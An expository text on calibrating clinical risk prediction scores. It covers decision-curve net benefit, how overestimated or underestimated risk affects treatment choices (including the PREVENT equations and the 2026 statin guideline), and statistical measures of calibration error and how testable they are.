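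Some choices stay with the developer even if calibration is perfect and nobody disputes the labels. The developer decides which event to predict, for example any prostate cancer or only high-grade cancer, and a clinic cannot convert one probability into the other. The developer also chooses the population on which the scores are right on average, and decides which tests are worth their cost as inputs, which affects which patients the model can tell apart. With a fixed budget, the developer might have to choose between the blood test that helps clinics A and B and the rival model that helps clinic C.

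## What miscalibrated risk scores do to treatment decisions

The theorem first assumes that the probabilities are exact. Real scores are often too high or too low, and a clinic that trusts them will treat some patients unnecessarily or miss some who should be treated. The harm depends on the size of the error and on the risk threshold at which the clinic treats. Medical researchers often measure this harm as a loss of net benefit.

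### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. The usual measures of a model, such as the AUC, ignore the consequences of decisions, and a full decision analysis often needs information that researchers would have to collect separately. Their method needs only the test data and a threshold. If a clinic with threshold t treats everyone who scores at least t, then among n patients

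net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of treated patients who do and don't have the event. The factor t/(1 − t), the odds of the threshold, is the harm the clinic assigns to a needless treatment divided by the benefit it assigns to a needed one. At a threshold of 10% this factor is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one needed treatment.

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the odds of the threshold as the exchange rate. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a value of 0.07 is worth as much as treating 7 patients in every 100 when all 7 need treatment. In the earlier examples, Clinic A gained 1,300 from the three-group model, with each benefit counted as 9. Dividing by 9 and by 1,000 patients gives a net benefit of 0.144.

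A model's net benefit should be compared with that of two policies that need no model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the overall event rate and t is the treatment threshold. This is positive when t is below π and negative when t is above it, so treating everybody is the better default for clinics with low thresholds and treating nobody is better for clinics with high ones.

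A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each model and one for each default. Readers find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and see which line is highest there. They have to settle on that threshold before looking at the curve. Vickers and colleagues warn against a common misreading, in which researchers see that a model does best between 30% and 40% and advise patients to adopt a threshold in that range.

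### Inflated scores at the three clinics

Suppose the developer of the three-group model delivers inflated scores, so that the groups with true rates of 5%, 20% and 60% receive scores of 12%, 40% and 80%. The AUC and the refinement are unchanged.

| Clinic | Threshold | Treats, calibrated scores | Net benefit | Treats, inflated scores | Net benefit | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
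| A | 10% | top two groups | 0.144 | everyone | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| B | 30% | top group | 0.086 | top two groups | 0.043 | −0.136 |
| C | 65% | nobody | 0 | top group | −0.029 | −1.271 |

With the inflated scores, Clinic A treats everyone, so the model doesn't help it choose whom to treat. With calibrated scores, it would leave 500 of every 1,000 patients untreated. Of these, 475 would avoid a needless treatment and 25 would have the event. Clinic A considers each missed event as bad as nine needless treatments, so the 25 misses would offset 225 of the 475 treatments avoided. The inflation therefore leaves the clinic worse off by the equivalent of 250 needless treatments per 1,000 patients.

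Clinic B also treats the middle group, which adds 60 patients who need treatment and 240 who don't, and it loses half its net benefit. Clinic C operates on 200 patients, of whom 60% have the event, although it considers the operation worthwhile only above a 65% risk, so it would do better without the model.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit in a way that shows what went wrong at clinic C:

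net benefit = (share treated)/(1 − t) × (event rate among the treated − t)

For clinic C, the net benefit is 0.2/0.35 × (0.60 − 0.65), or −0.029. A model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody exactly when the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. A clinic with outcome records can check both conditions by counting the events in each group.

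By the theorem, calibrated scores never do worse on average than either default, since a user of the score could still follow either one. In a small sample, even a calibrated model can do worse than a default by chance, so Hoessly recommends drawing confidence bands around decision curves. Vickers and colleagues are less keen on them, arguing that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected value, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They see confidence intervals as more useful for deciding whether to do more research.

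### Which users lose from high scores and which from low ones

Scores that are too low lead to worse decisions at low treatment thresholds. Suppose the developer provides scores of 2%, 8% and 35%. Clinics B and C make the same decisions as with calibrated scores. Clinic A now treats only the top group, and its net benefit is 0.111, slightly less than it would get by treating everyone. Among the 800 patients it leaves untreated, 10.6% have the event, above its 10% threshold.

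In *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate and AUC. They calculated the patients' true risks, then distorted them without changing their order. They call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Models that overestimated risk were sometimes harmful at treatment thresholds above the event rate, and models that underestimated risk were sometimes harmful at thresholds below it.

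When a clinic's treatment threshold is below the event rate, using a model that ranks patients correctly but overestimates every risk can't be worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The patients the model flags have an event rate above the average, and therefore above the threshold. The patients it doesn't flag have true risks below their scores, and therefore below the threshold. The model thus passes both of Hoessly's tests, though the clinic may lose some of the model's value. By the same reasoning in reverse, underestimation can't make a model worse than these defaults when the threshold is above the event rate.

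Van Calster and Vickers tried two other distortions. Scores too extreme, a common result of fitting a complicated model to too few patients, combined both faults, because low risks came out too low and high risks too high. Scores too close to the average reduced net benefit but were never harmful, since they only pushed decisions towards the better default. All the distortions mattered less when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the event rate.

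These results help in choosing between the Sunnybrook and PCPT models for prostate cancer. In the group of men used to compare the models, 40.7% had cancer. Sunnybrook had the higher AUC, but it underestimated risk at thresholds below that rate. At some of those thresholds it was harmful, because doing a biopsy on every man was better than following the model. PCPT overestimated risk at thresholds above 40.7% and was harmful at some of them. Few doctors would wait for a risk above 40% before doing a biopsy, so Sunnybrook's underestimation is likely to affect more decisions than PCPT's overestimation.

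A miscalibrated score can nearly double the number of people selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 and a version of the older Framingham score had nearly the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but QRISK2 was well calibrated and the Framingham version overestimated risk. At the traditional British treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham version would select 206. That threshold is well above the actual event rate, since fewer than 9% of men in British general practice had a cardiovascular event within ten years. According to Van Calster and Vickers, the Framingham version was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

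### From the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT

American doctors have had the same problem with a score that helped decide who was offered statins, which lower cholesterol. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the pooled cohort equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The accompanying guideline recommended statins for people whose risk was above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies that the benefit of a statin to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

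The equations overestimated risk when Mishra and colleagues checked them on 538 Black men from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a large American study that followed people for more than ten years. The average predicted risk was 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had an event within ten years.

In 2023 the American Heart Association developed a replacement, the PREVENT equations. These leave out race, which the old equations included, and add kidney function and statin use, with blood sugar and neighbourhood deprivation as optional inputs. Their risk estimates are much lower, averaging 4.3% to 4.7% in national survey data, compared with 8.0% to 9.1% for the old equations.

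Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, applied the old risk equations and PREVENT to the records of 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The average predicted risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. Of the 36,430 patients not taking statins, 9,541 qualified for them under the old equations. If doctors switched to PREVENT and kept the 7.5% threshold, 2,079 would qualify, a fall of 78.2%. Only 21 patients would newly qualify, and these had risk factors, such as kidney disease, that the old equations left out.

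Whether this fall would be good depends on how the 7.5% threshold was chosen. If it correctly reflects the harms and benefits of statins, most of the patients who would lose eligibility never needed the drug. Some doctors took this view, citing occasional muscle problems and diabetes as side effects, and an estimate that 78 people have to take a statin for one to avoid a cardiovascular event. Others replied that trials show a net benefit for people with ten-year risks as low as 3 to 5%, and that a threshold of 3% would still be cost-effective. An earlier national study, which Wright and colleagues cite, estimated that using PREVENT with the old thresholds for statins and blood pressure drugs would lead to 107,000 more heart attacks over ten years.

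Wright and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. At 3%, eligibility would rise by 27.5% instead of falling, so some threshold between 3% and 7.5% would keep the total about the same but select a different set of people. The table shows how eligibility would change in each group of untreated patients if doctors switched to PREVENT and a 3% threshold.

| Group | Change in eligibility |
|---|---|
| Women | +53.7% |
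| Men | +5.0% |
| White patients | +32.7% |
| Black patients | −4.7% |
| Aged 40–49 | −11.5% |
| Aged 50–59 | +48.1% |

PREVENT lowers risk scores by different amounts in different groups and ranks some patients differently, so no single threshold can restore every old treatment decision. If it had halved everyone's score, halving the threshold would have restored them all.

The loss of eligibility among Black patients could be the correction of an old error or the start of a new one. The old equations overestimated risk for the Black men in MESA. But Wright and colleagues cite an evaluation in the same study which found that PREVENT underestimated risk for its White, Black and Hispanic participants. (PREVENT's calibration may also differ between people who take statins and people who don't, which a later section covers.)

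### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026 the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline on cholesterol, and adopted PREVENT. It also changed the thresholds:

| Risk category | Pooled cohort equations | PREVENT | Advice under the 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% | healthy habits, with a statin reasonable for some people aged 30–59 |
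| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | consider a statin after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | start a high-intensity statin |

In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, an American Heart Association summary of the guideline, Khan and Eaton give accuracy as the reason for the new thresholds, introducing them with the words "With more accurate risk estimates". Accuracy alone does not justify lowering a threshold, because a better model changes neither the harm nor the benefit of treatment.

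One possibility is that the 7.5% threshold was always specific to the old equations. If scores near the threshold were inflated as much as the average score of the Black men in MESA, an old score of 7.5% meant a real risk of about 4.3%. Anyone who was content with treatment decisions at the old threshold should then want a new one between 4% and 5%. The new cut-offs look much like this kind of conversion, since they are 60%, 67% and 50% of the old ones. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimate that 78.2% of adults aged 40 to 75 without cardiovascular disease stay in the corresponding category.

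If the trial evidence supports giving statins at a real risk of 3 to 5%, then the 7.5% treatment threshold was too high, and the inflated scores partly made up for it. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) describes how this can happen. Suppose a treatment is so cheap and safe that everyone should have it, but a guideline reserves it for people at high risk. A model that overestimates risk will then do more good than a calibrated one because more people get the treatment, and correcting the model without lowering the threshold would make matters worse. An evaluator who counts the real costs may conclude that the miscalibrated model is better, when the fault is in the threshold.

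Diao and colleagues estimated the effect of the new guideline from a national health survey of 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79. They counted everyone who was taking a statin or would qualify for one. For people whom the guideline firmly recommends to take a statin, they separated the change of equations from the change of threshold:

- replacing the old equations with PREVENT, with the threshold still at 7.5%, removes 10.4 million adults
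- lowering the threshold to 5% brings back 7.4 million
- the net change is a loss of 3.0 million, from 77.5 million to 74.5 million

This total includes 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79, for whom the 2018 guideline made no recommendation based on a risk score. Among adults aged 40 to 75, the loss is 5.3 million.

If the total includes people for whom the guideline calls a statin "reasonable", however, it rises by 20.8 million under the new guideline, from 86.2 million to 107.0 million. Most of this increase comes from criteria other than the ten-year thresholds. The new guideline also considers a statin reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%, or whose LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL. Diao and colleagues found that the 30-year rule was the main cause of the increase. The share of people taking or eligible for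 a statin rises by 19.7 percentage points among those aged 50 to 59. It rises by 3.3 points among those aged 60 to 69, to whom the 30-year rule doesn't apply, and hardly changes among those aged 70 to 75.

The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* reports consistent results from a second analysis, an August 2026 study of adults who had no cardiovascular disease and were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. The share eligible to be considered for a statin rose from 26% under the old guideline to 41% under the new one, an increase of nearly 25 million people. Among those aged 30 to 59, 8 million qualified because their ten-year risk was at least 3%, and another 16 million had a lower ten-year risk but a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

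The 30-year rule bases treatment on a different prediction, which recalibrating ten-year scores could not have produced. Its rationale is that damage to the arteries builds up over decades, so early treatment may prevent events that a ten-year score doesn't count. The rule accounts for the largest part of the increase in eligibility, but its effect depends on the calibration of the 30-year scores, which are the hardest to check. Diao and colleagues could not check them because their survey has no 30-year outcomes, and they call for tests on other data.

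### Thresholds tuned to a miscalibrated score

The same problem can arise in the running example. Suppose clinic B has used the inflated scores of 12%, 40% and 80% for years. It has noticed from its records that patients who score 40% rarely need treatment, so it has raised its cut-off from 30% to 70%. It now treats only the top group and gets the full net benefit of 0.086. Then the developer corrects the scores to 5%, 20% and 60%. If the clinic keeps its cut-off of 70%, it treats nobody and its net benefit falls to zero.

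The clinic's workaround was sound for as long as the model stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues show that recalibration that keeps patients in the same order has the same effect on a single treatment decision as moving the cut-off on the original scores. But the adjusted cut-off reflects both the clinic's view of harm and benefit and the calibration error of one particular model. The clinic could apply the same view of harm and benefit to any calibrated model, but it has to work out the correction for error again whenever the model changes, and separately for each threshold.

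A guideline committee that sets a national threshold faces the same problem with less information, because it usually can't see what happens to each patient near the threshold. It can write down the harms and benefits behind the threshold, so that doctors who switch models know whether to keep it or convert it for the new model.

### How often anyone checks

Most developers of clinical models don't report whether their scores are calibrated. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use to predict whether a patient would have some future event. The models came from papers published between 2010 and the start of 2024.

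| Stage | Models tested | Calibration assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Development and internal testing | 56 | 18 (32%) |
| Testing on outside data | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Study of the model's impact in use | 38 | 11 (29%) |

Their list of the models records a decision curve for only one of the 56. Seven models had been updated after they went into use, four of them by recalibration. The review can't show how many of the unchecked models were miscalibrated, and developers may have made checks that they didn't publish. But a clinic that reads the papers would have no evidence about calibration for most of the models, and these were models already in use. (They don't include the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals installed before an outside test found that it performed poorly, and which a later section describes.)

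Saelmans and colleagues note that other systematic reviews have found similar proportions. More recent work suggests that the habit persists in at least some specialties. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (October 2026) finds that researchers judge tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children mainly by AUC, often ignore calibration and seldom report decision curves.

A calibration check can reveal large errors that are easy to fix. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the coronary arteries in patients with Kawasaki disease, an illness that mainly affects young children. Few patients develop these swellings, so the researchers added copies of such cases to the training data. As a result, the model predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred. Changing one number in the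 model, the intercept, made the predicted total match the observed one. The AUC could not have revealed the problem. Even after the correction, the model still overestimated the highest risks, and using it to decide whom to treat was no better than treating nobody at thresholds above 28%.

### Models that beat both defaults

One could object that this standard is too high. By Van Calster and Vickers' definition, a miscalibrated model is harmful only if it does worse than treating everybody or treating nobody, and many miscalibrated models do better than both. With its inflated scores, Clinic B's model has a net benefit of 0.043, compared with −0.136 for treating everybody and zero for treating nobody. The clinic should keep that model if the only alternative is a calibrated one that gives every patient a risk of 20.5%.

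A clinic can reasonably keep using a miscalibrated model that beats both defaults while someone fixes it, but the model still needs fixing. Clinic B could double its net benefit by correcting its model, without any new data about its patients. Mishra and colleagues cite an example from Kerr and colleagues of a miscalibrated model that beats both defaults but would have a substantially higher net benefit if corrected. They consider the miscalibration in that case clinically harmful too. The defaults are also the wrong comparison for a clinic that already has a model. Hoessly points out that the clinic should then compare a new model with the existing one.

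Mishra and colleagues also prove that a user who makes decisions at one threshold needs the scores to be calibrated only at that threshold. If a model ranks patients correctly, then among all relabellings of its scores that keep the order, net benefit at a given threshold is highest if and only if the scores are calibrated at that threshold.

Among Black men in MESA, the event rate was 7.1%, just below the treatment threshold of 7.5%, so treating nobody was better than treating everybody. Mishra and colleagues divide net benefit by the event rate, so that a perfect model scores 1 and treating nobody scores 0. The pooled cohort equations scored 0.175, better than treating everybody or nobody. The best possible relabelling would have scored an estimated 0.362.

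Standard recalibration, which shifts and stretches all the risk scores by the same formula to fit the observed outcomes, brought almost no improvement, with a score of 0.179. A version that gave more weight to patients with risks near the threshold scored 0.304. Correcting for testing the methods on the same men they were fitted to lowered these figures to 0.165 and 0.295. With only 538 men, the true difference could be small or zero. In larger simulations, the weighted method usually did better than the standard one, though sometimes only slightly.

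The weighted method gives up some accuracy far from the threshold to gain accuracy near it. That suits a health service in which every doctor uses the same threshold for the same drug. A developer who sells one model to clinics A, B and C can't use the method, because scores tuned to clinic B's threshold of 30% may be wrong at the other clinics' thresholds of 10% and 65%.

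## How much a calibration error can cost, and whether it can be measured

No real model is perfectly calibrated. Developers have a limited number of cases to train and test on, so some error remains even if the users' patients come from the same population. Users therefore need a weaker guarantee than the theorem's, namely that nobody who trusts nearly calibrated probabilities loses much. Whether this holds depends on how calibration error is measured, and the measures that protect every user are hard or impossible to estimate from data.

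### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap over all patients between the score v and the true rate c among patients with that score:

ECE = E|v − c|

The inflated scores are 12%, 40% and 80% for groups whose true rates are 5%, 20% and 60%. Weighting each group's error by its share of cases gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.135, so the scores are 13.5 percentage points too high on average.

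A forecast can have a large ECE without causing a particular user any loss. Hu and Wu's rain forecaster predicts 40% when the true rate is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%, which gives an ECE of 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing from these errors. Someone with a threshold of 30% carries the umbrella every day, although they should leave it at home on the 40% days. If a needless umbrella does 0.3 of harm and a needed one brings 0.7 of benefit, the loss on each of those days is the difference between the threshold and the true rate, which is 0.10. The average loss over all days is 0.05.

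### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu propose measuring calibration error by how much payoff a user loses by trusting the scores instead of corrected scores, which replace each stated rate with the true one. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, however many actions that user can choose from. It equals the largest swap regret among these users, and it is zero only if the predictor is calibrated.

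The limit on payoffs only sets the unit in which losses are measured. A clinic whose best and worst results differ by £10,000 per patient can multiply the CDL by £10,000 to get the most it could lose per patient.

Rescaling the umbrella carrier's payoffs so that the largest difference is 1 turns the loss of 0.05 into 0.05/0.7, or 0.071. A user with a threshold just below 40% loses about 0.167. The worst-placed user has three options: a bet on rain that pays 1 if it wins, the same bet on a dry day, or a safe payment slightly above 0.6. According to the forecasts, neither bet is ever worth more than 0.6, so this user always takes the safe payment, but the right bet would have won on 80% of days. This user loses almost 0.2 a day, and no user can lose more than 0.2, so the CDL is 0.2.

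For the inflated risk scores, the losses on the same scale are:

| User's threshold | Mistake | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (clinic A) | treats the 5% group | 0.028 |
| 30% (clinic B) | treats the 20% group | 0.043 |
| just below 40% | treats the 20% group | 0.100 |
| 50% | none | 0 |
| 65% (clinic C) | treats the 60% group | 0.015 |

For thresholds below 50%, this loss equals the loss of net benefit. Clinic D, which chooses between no treatment, tablets and an operation, gives tablets to the 5% group at an extra cost of 1.5 per patient in that group. Averaged over all patients, the extra cost is 0.75, or 0.0075 on this scale, because the clinic's costs run from 0 to 100.

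Hu and Wu prove that no user, however many actions they can choose from, can lose more than twice as much as the two-action user who loses most. So the CDL of the inflated scores lies between 0.10 and 0.20, and a developer can find this range by trying each threshold.

### What the ECE says about users' losses

The two measures are related by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an error of g in the probability changes the expected payoff of any action by at most g. The action the user picks may be worth g less than it seems, and the best alternative g more, so a user who trusts the score loses at most 2g. Averaging over all cases gives an upper bound of twice the ECE. The lower bound comes from a user whose loss is squared error. Miscalibration increases this user's expected loss by the average squared gap between the score and the actual frequency of the outcome among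 cases with that score, which is at least the square of the ECE.

How close the CDL comes to either bound depends on how the errors are spread across the scores. If an event always happens and the forecaster always says 99%, the ECE is 0.01, and someone whose threshold for acting is just above 99% loses about 0.01 every time. If a forecaster instead uses a hundred different scores equally often over 10,000 cases, and each score is one percentage point too high, the ECE is still 0.01. But any given threshold lies between the stated and the true rate for only about one score in a hundred, and by Hu and Wu's calculation the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008.

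A low ECE therefore limits every user's loss from miscalibration, but a high ECE is only weak evidence that any particular user is losing. With the inflated scores, the upper bound allows clinic D to lose 27 per patient when it actually loses 0.75. How low the ECE needs to be depends on how much the model is worth to the user. With calibrated scores, clinic A gains only 0.028 per patient over treating everyone, so the ECE would have to be below 0.014 for the bound to guarantee that trusting the model is better than having no model.

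The CDL is also easier to keep low than the ECE when an opponent picks the events. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can approach calibration in this setting, but over T rounds an opponent can force any forecaster's ECE to be at least on the order of T^(−0.472). Hu and Wu give a method that brings the CDL down to the order of (log T)/√T. Hardly any improvement on this is possible, because fair coin flips alone produce losses on the order of 1/√T.

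### U-calibration

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues proposed a less demanding measure, U-calibration error, in 2023. It is also a maximum over all users with payoffs between 0 and 1, but it compares each user's result with the result of always taking the single best action. Van Calster and Vickers use much the same standard to judge whether a model is harmful.

Hu and Wu show how much this standard can miss, using the predictor that gives 25% for cases in which the event never happens and 75% for cases in which it always does. Users with thresholds between 25% and 75% make no mistakes. Those with lower thresholds always act and those with higher ones never do, just as they would if the predictor gave every case the overall rate of 50%. Nobody does worse than with the best fixed action, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet a clinic with a threshold just below 25% treats every patient,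 although half need no treatment, and loses 0.167 per patient compared with using corrected scores. A U-calibration error of zero means that the model is no worse for users than having no model, but not that they can read its scores as probabilities.

### Why a sample cannot settle the question

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a measure of calibration should be actionable and testable. A measure is actionable if a low value guarantees that users who trust the scores lose little, and testable if a developer can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. The expected calibration error (ECE) and the calibration decision loss (CDL) are actionable, but neither is testable when a model's scores can take any value, as they can in logistic regression.

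Both measures depend on the true rate at each exact score. To learn how often patients with a score of 41.372% have the event, a developer needs many patients with that score, but a sample will usually contain only one. Bairaktari and colleagues turn this problem into a proof. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly between one third and two thirds and are perfectly calibrated. In any sample, every score is different, so the observed rate at each one is either 0% or 100%. In hindsight, a user with squared-error loss could have replaced every score with the outcome and had zero loss. Each score is at least a third away from its outcome, so the apparent loss from using the scores is at least 1/9, and about 0.24 on average, however large the sample is. A measure that bounds every user's loss on every set of cases must therefore be at least 1/9 here, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

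A better estimator doesn't help. Suppose that in one population, patients with scores near 50% have the event at random, half the time, while in another, the seventh decimal place of the score determines who has it. The ECE is close to zero in the first population and close to 0.5 in the second, but samples from the two look alike. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) cites a result that quantifies this problem for the squared version of the ECE. If a model's scores cover any interval around 50%, then for every estimator there is some population in which its average estimate is off by at least 0.125, regardless of sample size.

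A model with few distinct scores avoids this problem. The three-group model has only three rates to check, though a test on 1,000 patients would still show an ECE of about 0.015 by chance alone, slightly above the 0.014 that would reassure clinic A. Rossellini and colleagues prove that there is almost no other way to avoid the problem, because any procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every population must usually produce a model whose number of distinct scores is at most about the square of the sample size.

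The problem is also much easier for one user with two actions than for a developer who wants to reassure every user at once, which is the case the impossibility result covers. The single user's swap regret depends only on the event rates among the patients they treat and the patients they don't, the two rates Hoessly recommends checking. A few hundred records in each group give a fair estimate.

One earlier proposal was to measure the distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which the scores would have to change to match those of some calibrated model. Developers can estimate this distance, but Rossellini and colleagues show that even a tiny one doesn't guarantee users good decisions. Suppose 75% of patients will have the event, and a model gives 74.9% to everyone who will have it and 75.1% to everyone who won't. Moving each score by 0.1 percentage points would give every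 patient a score of 75%, which is calibrated. But a clinic that uses the original scores and treats patients above a 75% threshold would treat everyone who won't have the event and no one who will.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues look for a middle course by checking ranges of scores instead of single scores. Take all the patients with scores in some range, compare the number of events the model predicts among them with the number that occur, and divide the difference by the number of patients in the whole sample. The cutoff calibration error is the largest result over all possible ranges:

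cutoff error = max over intervals I of |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]|

where the factor 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 for patients in the range and 0 for everyone else. For the rain forecaster who says 40% and 60%, it is 0.1, because a range containing only one of the two forecasts covers half the days, and the error there is 0.2.

If a user chooses between two actions and the harm and benefit add up to 1, the user loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best rule that acts only on scores above a threshold. This comparison excludes rules that switch back and forth between acting and not acting as the score rises. Rossellini and colleagues defend the exclusion by pointing out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

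Bairaktari and colleagues object that the restriction is arbitrary and overlooks systematic over- or underconfidence. The second objection seems too strong. The rain forecaster is underconfident, and the cutoff error reflects this, since correcting 40% to 20% and 60% to 80% keeps the forecasts in order. But the cutoff error can miss errors that alternate in direction. If a model uses a hundred equally common scores between one third and two thirds, and they are alternately a third too low and a third too high, neighbouring errors cancel in any range. The cutoff error is then 0.003, although the ECE is 0.33. Users with only a few actions are still fairly safe, because their swap regret is at most proportional to the cutoff error times the number of actions.

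With 95% probability, the estimate from n cases is within 22.4/√n of the true cutoff error. The 1/√n rate is the fast one statisticians hope for, but the constant is large. With 10,000 cases the guaranteed margin is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 5 million. Estimates vary much less in practice than this bound allows. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues with 1,000 cases, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.015.

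Two common methods of recalibration also perform differently on this measure. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a rising step function fitted to the outcomes, and Rossellini and colleagues prove that its cutoff error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, for any population. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve instead, so some error remains even with unlimited data if the true rates don't follow such a curve.

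### Rounding the score before acting

Another approach is to change what users do with the score. Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full guarantee, against every possible swap of actions, but ask users to round the probability before choosing the best action for it. Many patients then share each rounded score, so a developer can check the outcome rate among them. Users control how they round, whereas they can't check an assumption about the form of the model's errors.

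The familiar version is binned ECE. The developer divides the scale into m equal bins, rounds every score down to the bottom of its bin, and computes the ECE of the rounded scores. Users who round the same way have swap regret of at most twice that ECE. Using more bins reduces the rounding error, which is about 1/m, but leaves fewer cases in each bin, so the observed rates are off by about √(m/T) in a sample of T cases. The best compromise is about T^(1/3) bins, or 22 for 10,000 cases, and the remaining error shrinks like T^(−1/3).

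Bairaktari and colleagues improve on this with the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), which applies the CDL to rounded scores. This helps because errors far from a user's threshold cause that user no loss. With a calibrated model, only the bins near the threshold matter, and their sampling errors add up to about m/T instead of √(m/T). The developer can then use about √T bins, or 100 for 10,000 cases. The rounding is random. In steps of 10%, a score of 37% becomes 40% with probability 0.7 and 30% with probability 0.3, which keeps the average at 37%. The measure ignores errors smaller than one step, and the number of steps is the power of two that best balances step size against the measured loss.

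| Measure | Whom a low value protects | How the sampling error shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, CDL | every user who trusts the exact score | it doesn't, if scores can take any value |
| Cutoff error | every user, compared with rules that keep the scores in order | T^(−1/2) |
| Binned ECE | every user who rounds first | T^(−1/3) |
| SCDL | every user who rounds first | T^(−1/2) × log T |

The rates for binned ECE and SCDL apply to calibrated models. No measure that gives users this kind of guarantee can do better than T^(−1/2), so SCDL is close to the limit. But the logarithm in its rate matters at realistic sample sizes. If the hidden constants were equal, SCDL's rate would be better than binned ECE's only beyond about 25 million cases.

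Rossellini and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to 500 simulated cases at a time. The true risks ranged from a straight line, which the model could fit well, to a U-shaped curve, which it could not. For a user with a threshold of 35%, the losses rose with the ECE and the cutoff error but were only weakly related to the distance from calibration. Bairaktari and colleagues repeated this set-up, estimating each measure from 1,000 new cases. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three of these measures.

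| True risk | SCDL | Binned ECE (10 bins) | Cutoff error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.030 ± 0.012 |
| Half and half | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.068 ± 0.016 |
| Mostly U-shaped | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.110 ± 0.016 |
| U-shaped | 0.076 ± 0.034 | 0.064 ± 0.065 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |

SCDL varied least in the first three rows, but its values are also smaller. The cutoff error varied less relative to its mean in the last two rows.

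They then reversed the model's scores, replacing each v with 1 − v, so that the best correction no longer preserved their order. The cutoff error was no longer correlated with the user's losses, as the theory predicts. SCDL was still moderately correlated with those losses, but less so than plain binned ECE, whose correlation remained high. The test was stricter than SCDL's guarantee requires, because the simulated user didn't round. Still, it gives little reason to prefer SCDL to the older measure for choosing the model that will minimize a user's losses.

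The guarantee is also loose. The nearly calibrated model in the first row has an SCDL of 0.016, so the user rounds to 64ths and can lose up to 2 × 0.016 + 2/64, or 0.063. That is more than twice what clinic A gains from a calibrated model. Random rounding could also lead a clinic to treat one of two patients with identical scores and not the other. Always rounding down avoids this and keeps the guarantees, but a tiny change in the scores can then make the measured error jump.

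### Comparing neighbours

In September 2026 Chatterjee and Barber proposed a measure that needs no bins. They sort the patients by score and take each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score. They then multiply each residual by that of the next patient in the list and average the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − vᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours have almost the same score and usually almost the same true rate. If patients who score 20% have the event 40% of the time, their residuals average 0.2, and the product of two independent residuals averages 0.04, the square of the gap. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. So rankECE approximates the squared ECE, the average of (v − c)².

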